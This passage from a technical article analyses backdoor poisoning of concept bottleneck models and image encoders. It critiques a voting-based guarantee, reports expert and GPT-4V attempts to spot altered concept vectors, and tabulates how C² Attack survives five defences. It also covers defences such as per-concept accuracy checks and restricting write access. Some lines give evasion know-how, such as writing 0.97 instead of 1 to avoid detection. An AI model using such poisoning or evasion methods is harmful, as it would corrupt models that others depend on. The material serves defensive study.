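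The proof also seems to leave out the effect of the false labels. Poisoning changes an example's label in every cluster, including clusters that contain no trigger concept, so a classifier can learn from false labels even if all its concepts are correct. Consistent with this, all four classifiers for CUB lost between 4 and 6 percentage points of clean accuracy under attack, although the trigger may also have affected all four clusters. The guarantee does not hold if it compares the poisoned model with one trained on entirely clean data. It could hold if the comparison model were trained with the same false labels but no altered concepts, but it would then not cover the harm those labels do.

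Even with that correction, the guarantee would cover only triggers written into the concept layer, and only if the attacker changed no other concepts. An altered photograph can change any of the 116 concept values on CUB, including some in every cluster. The guarantee would cover it only if the alteration affected no more concepts than the limit allows, which the defender cannot assume. *Guarding the Gate* does not test altered photographs, so it is unknown whether the voting would help against them in practice.

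### Looking for the trigger in a concept list

A person who sees the concept list might notice the trigger, but the three experts in the test by Lai and colleagues did no better than guessing. Their F1 scores, which combine the share of altered vectors found with the share of marked vectors that were altered, were 0.674, 0.340 and 0.061. The expert with the highest score marked 59 of the 60 vectors as altered, although only 30 were. Marking all 60 would have given 0.667. The expert with the lowest score marked only three vectors and was right about one.

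In three runs of the same test, GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that accepts images, received the photographs and labels as well as the concepts. It scored 0.605, 0.636 and 0.652, but wrongly marked all 30 clean vectors as altered in every run. This model therefore could not do the task with the prompt used, though newer models may do better.

One expert complained that much of the data was mislabelled anyway. Ordinary annotation errors can hide a trigger from anyone looking for odd combinations of attributes. A program might more easily detect values that an attacker writes directly, since 20 concepts at exactly 0 or 1 would stand out among an encoder's usual estimates. The attacker could avoid this check by writing 0.97 instead of 1.

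### Defences against natural concept triggers

Defences that clean up images work poorly against natural concepts, because they are designed to preserve what a picture shows. Hu and colleagues tested C² Attack against five defences:

| Defence | How it works | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 100% | 96.4% | 93.6% |
| ShrinkPad | Pads and crops the image to disturb triggers near its edges | 100% | 94.3% | 84.7% |
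| Autoencoder | Compresses and rebuilds the image | 98.8% | 93.9% | 80.6% |
| SCALE-UP | Looks for predictions that change with the image's scale | 92.2% | 92.6% | 83.0% |
| Fine-tuning | Retrains the model on a small clean dataset | 94.0% | 90.8% | 83.2% |
| ABL | Finds likely poisoned examples during training and makes the model unlearn them | 100% | 93.2% | 92.7% |

With BadNets, which uses a visible patch, the success rate was at most 3.1% after any of these defences. C² Attack was clearly harder to remove, but the CIFAR-10 column probably overstates the difference. The column's figures without a defence match those for the "airplane" trigger, and the target class in the CIFAR-10 tests was usually also "airplane". If both were "airplane" here, a defence that leaves airplanes recognisable would be counted as a failure. The results on the other two datasets are better evidence.

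However, an attack can survive purification without a concept trigger. Refool, which adds reflections to images, succeeded 75.1% to 95.4% of the time after autoencoder purification. Hu and colleagues also report that two detection methods for image encoders, SSL-Cleanse and DECREE, failed to detect C² Attack effectively. Much like Neural Cleanse, both methods search for small image patches that act as triggers.

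Concept-Thresholding Poisoning also survived an autoencoder, the only defence that Shen and colleagues tested, presumably because the rebuilt picture still shows a dog.

Fine-tuning should work better in principle, since training on correctly labelled photographs that contain the trigger teaches the model the opposite of what the attacker taught it. But if 1% of photographs contain the trigger, a clean set of 1,000 has only about 10 with the trigger. A defender could instead choose extra photographs for many different concepts.

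Testing accuracy separately for each concept could also expose these backdoors. A trigger that occurs in 1% of test photographs can lower overall accuracy by at most about one percentage point, which is easy to miss. But accuracy on those photographs should fall to nearly zero if the target label is wrong for most of them. For a captioning model, the defender could search for phrases that keep appearing with the same concept. Both tests need photographs of the trigger concept, so they would miss a trigger such as an object that only the attacker owns.

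### What restricting write access protects

An operator can limit write access to the concept layer by running the encoder and label head on the same secure server and not accepting concept values from outside. If experts need to correct concepts, the operator can record each change and require a second person to approve it. Limiting access blocks outsiders from writing a CAT trigger directly. It also stops them from making a clean model give a wrong answer by editing its concepts, so it is worthwhile even if nobody has planted a backdoor.

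Its effect on the other attacks is much smaller:

- An attacker with a copy of the encoder can still submit altered photographs. Keeping the encoder private may lower their success rate, but nobody has measured by how much.
- Natural concept triggers and edited weights are unaffected, because ordinary inputs set off the backdoor.
- In split learning, the participants have to send intermediate vectors for the system to work. The server can reject unusual vectors, but it can't take away write access altogether.
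- A dishonest employee with permission to correct concepts still has write access.

Restricting read access involves a harder trade-off. Hiding concept scores would make it harder for an outsider to copy the encoder or learn from failed attempts. But users would also lose the explanation that is the main reason to choose a concept bottleneck model, and honest experts could no longer spot and correct wrong concept predictions. An operator could show each concept only as present or absent, which gives an attacker less information per query but still lets a doctor see that the model has detected a bone spur.
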